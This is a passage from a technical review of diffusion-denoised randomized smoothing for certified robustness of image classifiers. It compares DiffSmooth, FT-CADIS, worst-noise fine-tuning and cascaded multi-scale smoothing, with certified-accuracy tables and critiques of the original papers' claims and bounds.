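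| SmoothAdv, DiffSmooth | 82.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data, alone | 80.8 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 39.4 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data, DiffSmooth | 85.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |

Up to radius 1.0, the Gaussian-trained network with DiffSmooth does about as well as the SmoothAdv network without it. Someone who has a diffusion model and a classifier trained on Gaussian noise can therefore skip adversarial training, which takes more compute, and lose little at these radii.

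How the noise settings are chosen matters at larger radii. Each DiffSmooth entry is the best of nine combinations of σ and σ′, whereas a method without local noise has only three values of σ to choose from. This hardly matters for the Gaussian-trained networks, since fixing σ′ = σ gives the same figures except at radius zero on CIFAR-10. It matters more for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10. If σ′ is always half of σ, as the rule suggests, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 26.8%, below the 28.8% that SmoothAdv reaches alone, and the two are practically equal at radius 2.0. DiffSmooth's advantage at these radii therefore depends on setting σ′ equal to σ.

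Zhang and colleagues do not always compare their highlighted improvements with the strongest competitor. Their introduction cites a rise from 42.8% to 59.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, but the 42.8% comes from plain Gaussian training, and SmoothAdv with extra data reaches 63.2% without a diffusion model. Their abstract claims a rise from 36.0% to 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. The 53.0% comes from BEiT, and the 36.0% comes from the same noise-trained BEiT at σ = 0.5 alone. Their main ImageNet results list that baseline at 38.4%, which must come from the run at σ = 1.0 and reduces the gain from 17 points to 14.6.

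*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, a later paper, trains the classifier on the denoised images. It reports 54.6% at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, also with a ResNet-110 but without local noise or extra data. These results are 3 and 5 points above DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv, but the result at radius 0.25 is 2 points below. The paper claims the best result to date at radius 0.75, but its comparison omits DiffSmooth, which reaches 57.0% there with extra data.

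### How close denoising brings the image to the original

Zhang and colleagues motivate local smoothing with a theorem. If the reverse process returns an image near the original, they reason, a little noise will move it into a region where a noise-trained classifier is stable. For the first part they rely on their Theorem 1, the bound that excludes no image at σ = 1.0. Let x be the original, y the noisy copy, D the number of colour values and x̂ the output of the full random reverse process. With probability at least 1 − η,

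‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖ + √(1/ᾱ − 1) · C_η + τC

C_η = √(D + 2√(D ln(1/η)) + 2 ln(1/η)), τ = ½ ln(1/ᾱ)

where ᾱ belongs to the matching timestep and C limits how steeply the log-density of noisy images can change. Since √(1/ᾱ − 1) is the noise level on the −1 to 1 scale, the middle term equals σC_η after conversion to the 0 to 1 scale, and C_η is slightly larger than √D.

The theorem describes y as differing from x only by an attacker's perturbation, which would make the first term small. But in certification the reverse process starts from the noisy copy, so ‖y − x‖ is the length of the added noise, about σ√D. The first two terms together come to about 2σ√D, twice the distance between the noisy copy and the original. The denoiser's output could violate this bound only if it were farther from the original than the noisy copy is.

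The theorem adapts an earlier one by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, who add noise to an attacked image and then run the reverse process to remove the attack. Their bound has the attacker's perturbation as its first term and a constant √2 times as large as C_η. Zhang and colleagues describe their own constant as half of the earlier one, but the ratio is √2. They save this factor by moving the added noise into the first term, and for certification that makes the total larger. The table compares the two bounds with η = 0.001, leaving out the term τC and assuming no attack. Distances are on the 0 to 1 scale, and the ImageNet rows use the diffusion model's image size of 256 × 256:

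| Dataset | σ | Noisy copy to original | Nie and colleagues' bound | Theorem 1 | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | 0.25 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 28.4 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 41.1 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 55.4 | 82.2 | 113.5 | 55.4 |
| ImageNet (D = 196,608) | 0.25 | 110.9 | 157.7 | 222.4 | 443.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 221.7 | 315.4 | 444.7 | 443.4 |
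| ImageNet | 1.0 | 443.4 | 630.8 | 889.4 | 443.4 |

Even without the omitted term, the bound in Theorem 1 allows any image at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.25 it allows every colour value to move by half the range from black to white. The omitted term loosens the bound further. For a typical noisy copy, C must be at least about 2√D/√(1 − ᾱ), which adds about 14 to the bound on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

A bound of this form also could not show that denoising helps. Nie and colleagues point out that their bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise and runs no diffusion, which leaves the attacked image unchanged. They reasonably use the theorem to argue for keeping the noise low.

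Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, directly measured the distances from the original images under small attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were about 1.1 from the originals. The distance rose to 3.1 after the reverse process alone, which is the setting of Theorem 1, and to 3.6 when they added noise before removing it. A deterministic sampler gave 2.8. The processed images were also less similar to the originals by a measure of visual structure, and the pattern held on ImageNet. Diffusion models thus made classifiers more robust to these attacks while moving the images further from the originals.

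In certification, however, the noisy copy starts 13.9 or more from the original, and a well-trained one-step denoiser brings it closer on average. The training objective gives a better argument for this than Theorem 1. One-step denoising approximates the conditional mean, which minimises the expected squared error, so on average it must do better than leaving the noisy copy unchanged, which gives a squared error of about σ²D. A perfect random draw has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean, because the original and the draw are independent samples from the same distribution given the noisy copy. DiffSmooth uses the one-step output, which is the closer of the two on average, and does not run the process that Theorem 1 describes.

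The actual distance is easy to compute. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives the exact expression for one step, which on the 0 to 1 scale is

x̂ − x = σ(ε − ε̂)

where ε is the noise that the defender added and ε̂ is the network's prediction of it. In the study's measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance grew with σ, both in pixel values and in the perceptual measure LPIPS. Comparing σ‖ε − ε̂‖ with the length of the local noise, σ′√D, on a few dozen images would show how large the denoiser's errors are next to the noise that the classifier trained on.

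## Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

*DiffSmooth* adds noise to the denoised image so that it suits a classifier trained on noisy photographs. One can instead leave the denoised image as it is and fine-tune the classifier, which means training the pretrained network a little longer on photographs that have been noised and then denoised. The proof of the certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier.

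### The plain recipe

Carlini and colleagues tried the simplest version on CIFAR-10. They added noise to each training photograph at the σ of the certificate, denoised it in one step, and trained the classifier to return the photograph's original label. For a photograph with label y and M denoised copies x̂₁, …, x̂_M, the loss is

L = (1/M) Σᵢ CE(f(x̂ᵢ), y)

where f is the classifier and CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the confidence that f gives to y. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with the best σ at each radius:

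| Classifier | Fine-tuning | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | none | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet | plain | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | none | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT | plain | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning raises the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy by 6 to 10 points at radii above zero and the ViT's by about 3. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, trained only on CIFAR-10 images, is slightly ahead of the ViT at the two largest radii. Most of the ViT's earlier advantage at those radii evidently came from its tolerance of blur, which a network can learn with a modest amount of training. The Wide-ResNet's gain is largest at high noise. At σ = 1.0 and radius 1.0, its certified accuracy rises from 13.6% to 29.9%.

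Carlini and colleagues did not repeat this on ImageNet. They give no reason, but it was probably because the diffusion model has to denoise every training image on every pass, which takes far more compute on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion model and ViT together process 825 images per second, so one pass over the 50,000 training images takes a minute. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and needs a diffusion model eleven times as large. They report a delay of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32, but this is more likely the time for a whole batch, since a later ImageNet run by Jang and colleagues works out at about 0.06 seconds per denoised image. One pass on one GPU would then take about 17 hours rather than 22 days, and each σ needs several passes.

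### What a hallucinated image teaches the classifier

Plain fine-tuning gives every denoised image the label of its original photograph. If the denoiser turns a cat into what is clearly a fox, fine-tuning trains the classifier to label the fox "cat". Jang and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier perform worse on new images, because it has to memorise pictures that look nothing like their labels.

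Such a copy can also dominate the loss. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a confidence of 0.9 on three denoised copies of a cat photograph and 0.01 on a fourth, which shows a fox. The first three copies add about 0.1 each to the loss and the fourth adds 4.6, or 94% of the total. Yet the average confidence in "cat" is 0.68, so averaging over the copies already classifies the photograph correctly.

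*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Ali Hedayatnia and colleagues, uses Jensen's inequality to show that the plain loss is at least as large as the loss of the averaged confidences, which is the one that matters for the smoothed classifier. Lowering the plain loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the second. But the two losses differ most when the copies disagree, as they do here (the plain loss is 1.23 and the other is 0.39), so much of the training goes into copies that fine-tuning may be unable to fix.

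The argument about wrong labels is weaker than it looks, though. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is smallest when the classifier's confidence in each class equals the fraction of similar-looking denoised images that came from that class. If 80% of the foxlike images came from foxes and 20% from cats, the ideal classifier gives "fox" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and still predicts "fox". If 60% came from cats, it predicts "cat", which looks absurd but is right more often. The odd labels are useful information about what the denoiser does. They do harm when the training set is small enough for a large network to memorise individual images, and perhaps when they make the classifier so unsure that its prediction changes between noisy copies of an image.

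### Selecting usable images

Jang and colleagues' method, FT-CADIS (Fine-Tuning with Confidence-Aware Denoised Image Selection), trains only on denoised images that the classifier can already recognise. It develops an idea from *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, in which Jeong, Kim and Shin observe that making a smoothed classifier more robust on one input can reduce its accuracy on others. Their method uses a network's confidence while training it from scratch, and that confidence stays low on ImageNet. Jang and colleagues start from a pretrained classifier, whose predictions are already fairly good.

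For each training photograph x with label y, one training step does the following:

1. Make M noisy copies and denoise each in one step.
2. Label the denoised copies with the current classifier. Those labelled y form the usable set U, and the rest count as hallucinated.
3. If U is empty, add the one copy on which the classifier is closest to answering y.
4. Compute the two loss terms below and update the classifier.

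The selective cross-entropy teaches the classifier to recognise the usable copies:

L_SCE = (1/M) Σ CE(f(x̂ᵢ), y), summed over the copies in U

The sum is divided by M regardless of the size of U, so an image with one usable copy out of four gets a quarter of the weight of an image with four usable copies.

The masked adversarial loss makes the classifier's answer stable around the denoised images:

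L_MAdv = 1[|U| = M] · maxᵢ max_{‖a‖ ≤ a_max} KL(f(x̂ᵢ + a), ŷ)

Here ŷ is the average of the classifier's confidences over the M copies, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of confidences is from another. For each copy, a simulated attack searches for the small change a, no longer than a_max, that moves the classifier's confidences furthest from ŷ, and the loss uses the copy with the largest divergence. The factor 1[|U| = M] is 1 if all M copies are usable and 0 otherwise, which restricts the attack to photographs that survive denoising reliably. The attack changes the image after denoising, so computing it does not require gradients through the diffusion model.

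The total loss is L_SCE + λ · L_MAdv. A larger λ favours stability over accuracy.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ViT-B/16, 86 million parameters | ViT-B/16, 87 million parameters |
| Parameters updated | all | 0.9 million |
| Noisy copies M | 4 | 2 |
| Attack steps | 4 | 1 |
| a_max | 0.25, raised to 0.5 after 10 epochs at σ = 1.0 | 0.25 |
| λ at σ = 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 2 |
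| Epochs | 30, stopping at 20 | 10, stopping at 5 |
| Optimizer and batch size | AdamW, 128 | AdamW, 128 |
| Base learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ at σ = 1.0) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ (2 × 10⁻⁴ at σ = 0.25) |
| Training time per σ | 8 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti | 51 hours on four RTX A6000 |

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A, which here have rank 4. They add these corrections to the query and value matrices of every attention layer and also train the final classification layer. With a width of 768 and 1,000 classes, the final layer has about 769,000 of the 0.9 million trained parameters.

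Updating all 87 million parameters instead of using LoRA raises the average certified radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.001 to 1.013, and takes 11.2 GPU-days rather than 8.4. LoRA's time saving is modest because the denoiser still has to run on every copy.

### Certified accuracy with FT-CADIS

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues used the same diffusion model and ViT as Carlini and colleagues and tested on the whole test set with N = 100,000, so the comparison is a fair one. Certified accuracy (%), again with the best σ at each radius, was:

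| ViT on CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| FT-CADIS | 88.7 | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

FT-CADIS is 1 to 6 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning at radii above zero and 2.5 points less accurate at radius zero. The gap at radius zero is larger at σ = 0.5, where FT-CADIS reaches 74.9%, compared with 81.5% for plain fine-tuning and 77.0% for no fine-tuning. At radius 1.5, FT-CADIS reaches 24.2%, below the 30.4% of the best ensembles trained directly on noise.

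On ImageNet, with 1,000 images and N = 10,000, Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT had a certified accuracy of 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 46.4% at 1.5, 39.4% at 2.0 and 30.7% at 2.5. Carlini and colleagues' off-the-shelf BEiT had 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1% and 29.5% at the first four radii. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.896 to 1.001. The ViT is less than a third the size of BEiT, but Jang and colleagues give no result for it without fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much the fine-tuning itself added.

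The baseline is uncertain too. When Xiao and colleagues reran the off-the-shelf method on 500 images, they measured 59.8% at radius 1.0 and 47.0% at radius 1.5, about the same as FT-CADIS, but only 31.0% at radius 2.0. FT-CADIS's improvement over the baseline is therefore best supported at radius 2.0.

### What the selection contributes

Jang and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0. ACR is the average certified radius, and the other columns give certified accuracy in per cent:

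| Loss | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| No selection in the cross-entropy | 0.726 | 52.4 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| No mask on the adversarial loss | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Plain cross-entropy only | 0.633 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |

Selection lowers accuracy by 4.3 points at radius zero and raises it by 1.8 points at radius 1.5. The drop at radius zero contradicts the stated motive, which was to prevent a loss of accuracy from learning wrong labels. The smoothed classifier is more accurate there when it also trains on the hallucinated images, as one would expect if their labels carry information. Selection seems to act more like an inner vote. It strengthens predictions on photographs whose copies the classifier mostly gets right, at the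 expense of the others, so the remaining accuracy extends to larger radii.

Most of the gain over plain fine-tuning comes from the masked adversarial loss, which raises the average radius by 0.093 without selection. Selection adds another 0.058.

Fine-tuning needs the mask. Without it, certified accuracy is 10.2% at every radius from 0.75 to 1.5, which is what a classifier would score on ten classes if it gave nearly every image the same label. The adversarial loss compares the classifier's answers with their average, so giving the same answer every time makes the loss zero. The mask prevents this because a photograph counts toward the loss only if the classifier labels all its copies correctly.

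Because the selection rule cannot distinguish a blurred cat from a clear fox, it may discard images that are merely difficult. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, so an image can return once the classifier has learned to recognize it. Their ablation supports this. Keeping the original classifier's selection throughout gave an average radius of 0.626 at σ = 1.0, no better than plain fine-tuning, while repeating the selection gave 0.783. But the classifier learns a rejected image only indirectly, through similar images, and the 4.3 points lost at radius zero suggest that some valid images never return.

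The rule also lets some hallucinations through, because step 3 keeps one copy of every photograph even if every copy shows the wrong object. With M = 2, as on ImageNet, a photograph whose copies are each wrong 40% of the time would have no usable copy in 16% of steps if the errors were independent, and in more if they tended to occur together.

Users can raise λ or M to trade certified accuracy at small radii for certified accuracy at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 lowered certified accuracy at radius zero from 75.7% to 68.6% and raised it at radius 1.5 from 22.8% to 28.5%. Raising M from 1 to 8 had almost the same effect (75.6% to 70.4% at radius zero, 21.6% to 27.9% at radius 1.5), but it requires eight times as many denoisings.

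### Training against the worst noise

Hedayatnia and colleagues instead look for hard images. They attribute the covariate shift to the diffusion model's error in estimating the noise, since the denoised image differs from the original by σ times that error.

Even a perfect denoiser cannot predict the noise exactly when several clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so a better diffusion model would reduce the shift only up to a point. Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers so that the classifier keeps its label. Hedayatnia and colleagues consider retraining the diffusion model in the same way, but decide that this would take too much computation and fine-tune the classifier instead.

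Their objective asks the classifier to be right under the worst noise rather than typical noise:

min over f of E[ max over ε of CE(f(x̂(ε)), y) ]

where x̂(ε) is the one-step result when the added noise is ε. Nobody can search over all ε, and nobody should want to, since some values of ε would turn a cat photograph exactly into a photograph of a fox. They start from ordinary Gaussian noise and take one step uphill on the loss:

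ε ← ε + η · sign(∇_ε CE(f(x̂(ε)), y))

with a step size η of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The new noise goes through the same noising and denoising, and the classifier trains on the result with the label y. Each training image needs two runs of the diffusion model and one backward pass through it, which FT-CADIS avoids. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a single step on both datasets because further steps lengthen training considerably.

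Changing the noise by Δ is the same as changing the photograph by σΔ, because x + σ(ε + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σε. The method therefore does to the whole pipeline roughly what SmoothAdv does to a classifier without a denoiser. On CIFAR-10, changing the noise by 0.1 in every colour value moves the photograph by about 5.5σ, which exceeds 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify. A fixed step this large could itself cause hallucinations. Hedayatnia and colleagues warn that η must be small enough to preserve the image's content, but their method has no test to reject images whose content has changed.

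The experiments use 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, all with N = 10,000. On MNIST, the highlighted gain over plain fine-tuning is from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25. This gain means little, because the paper also reports certified accuracies that differ by up to about 2 points between two identical procedures. Both take one step of 0.1, and one of them also limits the total change to 0.1, which a single step of that size can never exceed.

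### Comparing the two methods

Hedayatnia and colleagues do not cite FT-CADIS or compare their method with it, although it appeared a year earlier. The two papers' experiments are most similar on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where both groups used ResNet-110, a small network, with the same kind of diffusion model.

The published average certified radii (ACR) are not directly comparable. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average of 1.367 with 79% accuracy at radius zero. The usual definition counts the other 21% of images as zero, which would limit the average to 1.26, because no radius in this setting can exceed 1.60. Their figures fit their certified accuracies if they averaged over only the correctly classified images. Multiplying their averages by the accuracy at radius zero converts them to the usual definition, and the ACR columns below use the converted values.

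| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues: no fine-tuning | 0.67 | 75.0 | 50.2 | 30.9 | 15.6 |
| Jang and colleagues: FT-CADIS | 0.75 | 68.8 | 53.9 | 38.3 | 23.4 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues: no fine-tuning | 0.50 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 23.0 | 9.0 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues: plain fine-tuning | 0.77 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
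| Hedayatnia and colleagues: worst-noise training | 0.84 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 32.0 |

Worst-noise training is more accurate than FT-CADIS at every radius, and it raises accuracy at radius zero, where FT-CADIS lowers it. But the two groups' starting accuracies are 13 points apart at radius zero, so their ResNets or training set-ups differed. Hedayatnia and colleagues' plain fine-tuning also beats FT-CADIS, and at radius 1.0 it beats the much larger fine-tuned networks of Carlini and colleagues by more than 6 points. Something other than the loss function probably explains part of these gaps. The safer comparison is within Hedayatnia and colleagues' own experiment, where worst-noise training gains 2 to 7 points over plain fine-tuning on the same 500 images.

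On ImageNet, they used a version of BEiT with 87 million parameters, close in size to Jang and colleagues' ViT. The ACR column is for σ = 0.5, and the accuracies (%) take the best σ at each radius:

| Method on ImageNet | Test images | ACR | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 1.00 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |
| No fine-tuning | 100 | 0.91 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
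| Plain fine-tuning | 100 | 1.00 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 |
| Worst-noise training | 100 | 1.08 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 |

With 100 images the standard error is about 5 points, which is too large to rank the three fine-tuning methods. The plain recipe does work on ImageNet, gaining between 5 and 9 points at every radius in the table, and its average radius is level with that of FT-CADIS. It is a good method to try first, and an adversarial term is worth adding if large radii matter. Both groups found that such a term helped, although one attacked only the easy photographs and the other made every photograph harder.

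### What a fine-tuned classifier gives up

Fine-tuning adapts the classifier to one diffusion model at one noise level, whereas an off-the-shelf classifier can be used with any denoiser and any σ, as long as it tolerates the blur. Jang and colleagues train and certify at the same σ, so covering three noise levels on ImageNet takes about 25 GPU-days, and a new diffusion model would require repeating the fine-tuning. Swapping the denoiser without retraining keeps the certificate valid but may lower certified accuracy. LoRA keeps storage small, since all three levels can share the frozen ViT, with 0.9 million extra parameters for each.

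The restriction matters more for methods that vary σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level across inputs and builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser and a classifier. A classifier fine-tuned only at σ = 0.5 would suit this method poorly.

Fine-tuning also needs access to the classifier's weights. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for a commercial image classifier that customers can only query, which denoised smoothing handles well without fine-tuning.

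The last limit on accuracy is the information in the noisy copy, and one-step denoising need not remove any of it. The derivative of a perfect denoiser's output with respect to the noisy copy is the covariance of the possible clean images divided by σ². Wherever those images vary in every direction, different copies therefore give different outputs, and a classifier could in principle learn to use all the information in the copy. How close the trained classifiers come to this limit is unknown, but the ViT had probably not reached it at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy at radius zero after plain fine-tuning was 54.4%, compared with 61.6% for Hedayatnia and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-110.

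Beyond that limit, training can only teach the classifier to guess well by favouring the class that appears more often in the training set. ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced, but those in many real datasets are not, and a classifier fine-tuned on such a dataset would learn the same bias towards common classes that a perfect denoiser has.

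## Adapting the noise level or the guidance to each image

Fine-tuning improves the classifier at a given σ, but the procedure still adds the same amount of noise to every image, and some images can be classified correctly under more noise than others. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, raised σ for each training image until the correct label fell below half of the votes. Ships stayed above that threshold at much higher σ than most other classes, possibly because the sea in the background identifies them. Their method therefore tries several noise levels on each image. Shpilevskiy and colleagues keep one σ and feed the original image back into the denoiser while it runs. Either change invalidates the usual certificate unless the proof also covers the rule for adapting to each image.

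### Why the best σ for each image gives false radii

The obvious way to adapt the noise level is to certify each image at several levels and report the largest radius. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of a cat photograph's noisy copies "cat" at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 1.0 it labels only 55% "cat" and the other 45% "fox". Ignoring sampling error, the radii are 0.58 and 0.13, so this method selects σ = 0.25 and reports 0.58.

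An attacker now moves the photograph by 0.40. In the worst case, the share of "cat" at σ = 0.25 falls to 77%, which gives a radius of 0.18, and the share of "fox" at σ = 1.0 rises to 61%, which gives 0.27. This time the program picks σ = 1.0 and returns "fox", although 0.40 is well inside the reported radius.

Each certificate is correct for its own smoothed classifier, but the attack changes which classifier makes the prediction. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about methods whose noise depends on the input. The certificate assumes that the clean and attacked images go through the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution.

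Jeong and Shin derive a correct radius for the largest-radius rule. It is half the gap between the winning radius and the highest σΦ⁻¹(q) for any wrong class at any noise level, where q is that class's share of the labels. For the cat photograph, this is half the gap between 0.58 and −0.13, or 0.35. The rule requires full sampling at every noise level for every image, so they prefer one that needs less computation.

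Tables that list the best σ at each radius have a milder problem. Each entry is a valid result for one smoothed classifier, but no single classifier achieves the whole row. Jeong and Shin therefore compare their method with individual noise levels.

### The cascade

Their rule, called cascaded smoothing, works through the noise levels from the highest down:

1. Classify many noisy copies at the highest σ.
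2. If one class has a share above a threshold p₀, return it and stop. They use p₀ = 0.5.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the next lower σ.
4. If no class passes the threshold at any level, abstain.

Suppose the cascade stops at level k, with noise σ_k, and returns the label c. An attack can change the answer by pushing the share of c at level k below p₀, or by pushing another class above p₀ at a higher level, where the cascade would then stop early. If c itself rises above p₀ at a higher level, the answer stays the same.

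Jeong and Shin limit both changes with a result that they take from the 2019 paper on SmoothAdv. Moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's share by at most d/σ. The certified radius is therefore the smallest of these distances:

- σ_k · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)]
- σ_j · [Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(q)], for every higher level j and every wrong class

Here p is a lower bound on the share of c at level k, and q is an upper bound on the wrong class's share at level j. Implementations should use this form because the general version in Jeong and Shin's appendix takes a minimum with zero where a maximum seems intended. Taken literally, that version would give a radius of zero to every image that passes to a lower level.

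An image might be classified as "cat" on 45% of noisy copies and "fox" on 40% at σ = 1.0, but as "cat" on 95% at σ = 0.5. The lower noise level alone would give a certified radius of 0.82. However, a perturbation of size 0.25 could give "fox" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is only 0.25. If no wrong class exceeded 10% at σ = 1.0, that limit would be 1.28 and the certified radius would be 0.82.

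The cascade also stops too early on some images. It stops at σ = 1.0 on the photograph that the classifier labels "cat" on 55% of copies at that level, and certifies a radius of 0.13. With the threshold p₀ at 0.6, the photograph passes to σ = 0.25 and gets a radius of 0.38. But a higher threshold also shortens every radius that the highest noise level certifies. On CIFAR-10, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased certified accuracy at radius zero from 81.1% to 83.9% and lowered it at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

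In practice, the program has to estimate the shares by sampling. If the confidence interval for the leading share includes p₀, the program cannot tell whether the ideal cascade would stop at that level, so it abstains. Jeong and Shin use the Clopper–Pearson bound for the returned label and Goodman intervals, which cover all classes at once, for the other classes. They also divide α by the number of levels they have tried. Goodman intervals are approximations that work best with large counts, but most ImageNet classes receive no votes. An exact upper bound for each class, with α divided among the classes, avoids the approximation and is still tight, at about 0.14% for a class with no votes in 10,000.

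### Making the denoiser less sure when it is wrong

The cascade works only if the high noise levels give no majority when they would be wrong, so it fails when the denoiser keeps producing the same wrong class. In the earlier example of two similar dog breeds, where the wrong one is ten times as common, a perfect denoiser picks the wrong breed for 68% of noisy copies at σ = 1.0 but only 0.09% at σ = 0.25. The cascade would stop at σ = 1.0 and certify the wrong breed with a radius of up to 0.47.

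Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model and leave the classifier unchanged. They add two terms to its usual training loss:

- **Brier loss.** If the classifier labels the denoised image correctly, or gives no class a confidence above 0.5, this term is the squared distance between its confidences and the correct answer. It pushes the denoiser towards images that the classifier recognises with confidence.
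- **Anti-consistency loss.** If two noisy copies of a photograph receive the same wrong label, this term holds the confidences for one copy in place and penalises the sum of squared confidences for the other. That sum is smallest when the confidence is spread evenly over all classes, so the two copies stop agreeing.

Diffusion calibration fine-tunes the diffusion model, and Li and colleagues used it as a baseline for their consistency model. Fine-tuning took 1.5 days on one A100 GPU for CIFAR-10 and four days on eight V100s for ImageNet. One fine-tuned diffusion model then works for every σ, whereas Jang and colleagues' method needs a separately trained classifier for each. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning the denoiser raised the average certified radius from 0.639 to 0.664, the same gain as fine-tuning the classifier, and doing both gave 0.673.

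Jeong and Shin recommend their method for classifiers that customers can only query. But both of its losses need gradients through the classifier, so fine-tuning for such a classifier would require a substitute network, like those Salman and colleagues used.

### What the cascade gains and loses

For ImageNet, Jeong and Shin used the usual diffusion model with a ViT classifier that is 85.2% accurate on clean images. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with N = 10,000, and the average certified radius (ACR):

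| Method | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 alone | 0.517 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 alone | 0.703 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 alone | 0.538 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Cascade over all three | 0.752 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.775 | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

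The paper highlights that the cascade more than doubles accuracy at radius zero compared with σ = 1.0 alone, and keeps the large radii. Compared with the best single level, however, it loses 19 points at radius 0.5 and 12 points at radius 1.0 before fine-tuning. Many of the lost images probably have a bare majority at σ = 1.0 and stop there with a small radius, like the cat photograph.

The apparent 2-point gain at radius 2.0 cannot come from the cascade. The two lower levels cannot certify a radius above 1.6, so every image certified at 2.0 stopped at σ = 1.0, where the cascade is identical to the single classifier. The figures can therefore vary by 2 points between runs or test samples.

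On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin split the errors at radius zero into images with no majority and images with a wrong majority. With σ = 1.0 alone, these were 43.8% and 7.6% of images. The cascade cut the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%, because each additional noise level is another chance to stop at a wrong answer. Fine-tuning with the anti-consistency loss alone lowered the share of wrong majorities to 11.4%. Adding the Brier loss raised it to 16.8%, higher than without fine-tuning, but also gave the highest average certified radius. The Brier loss evidently makes the classifier more confident in some wrong answers as well as in right ones.

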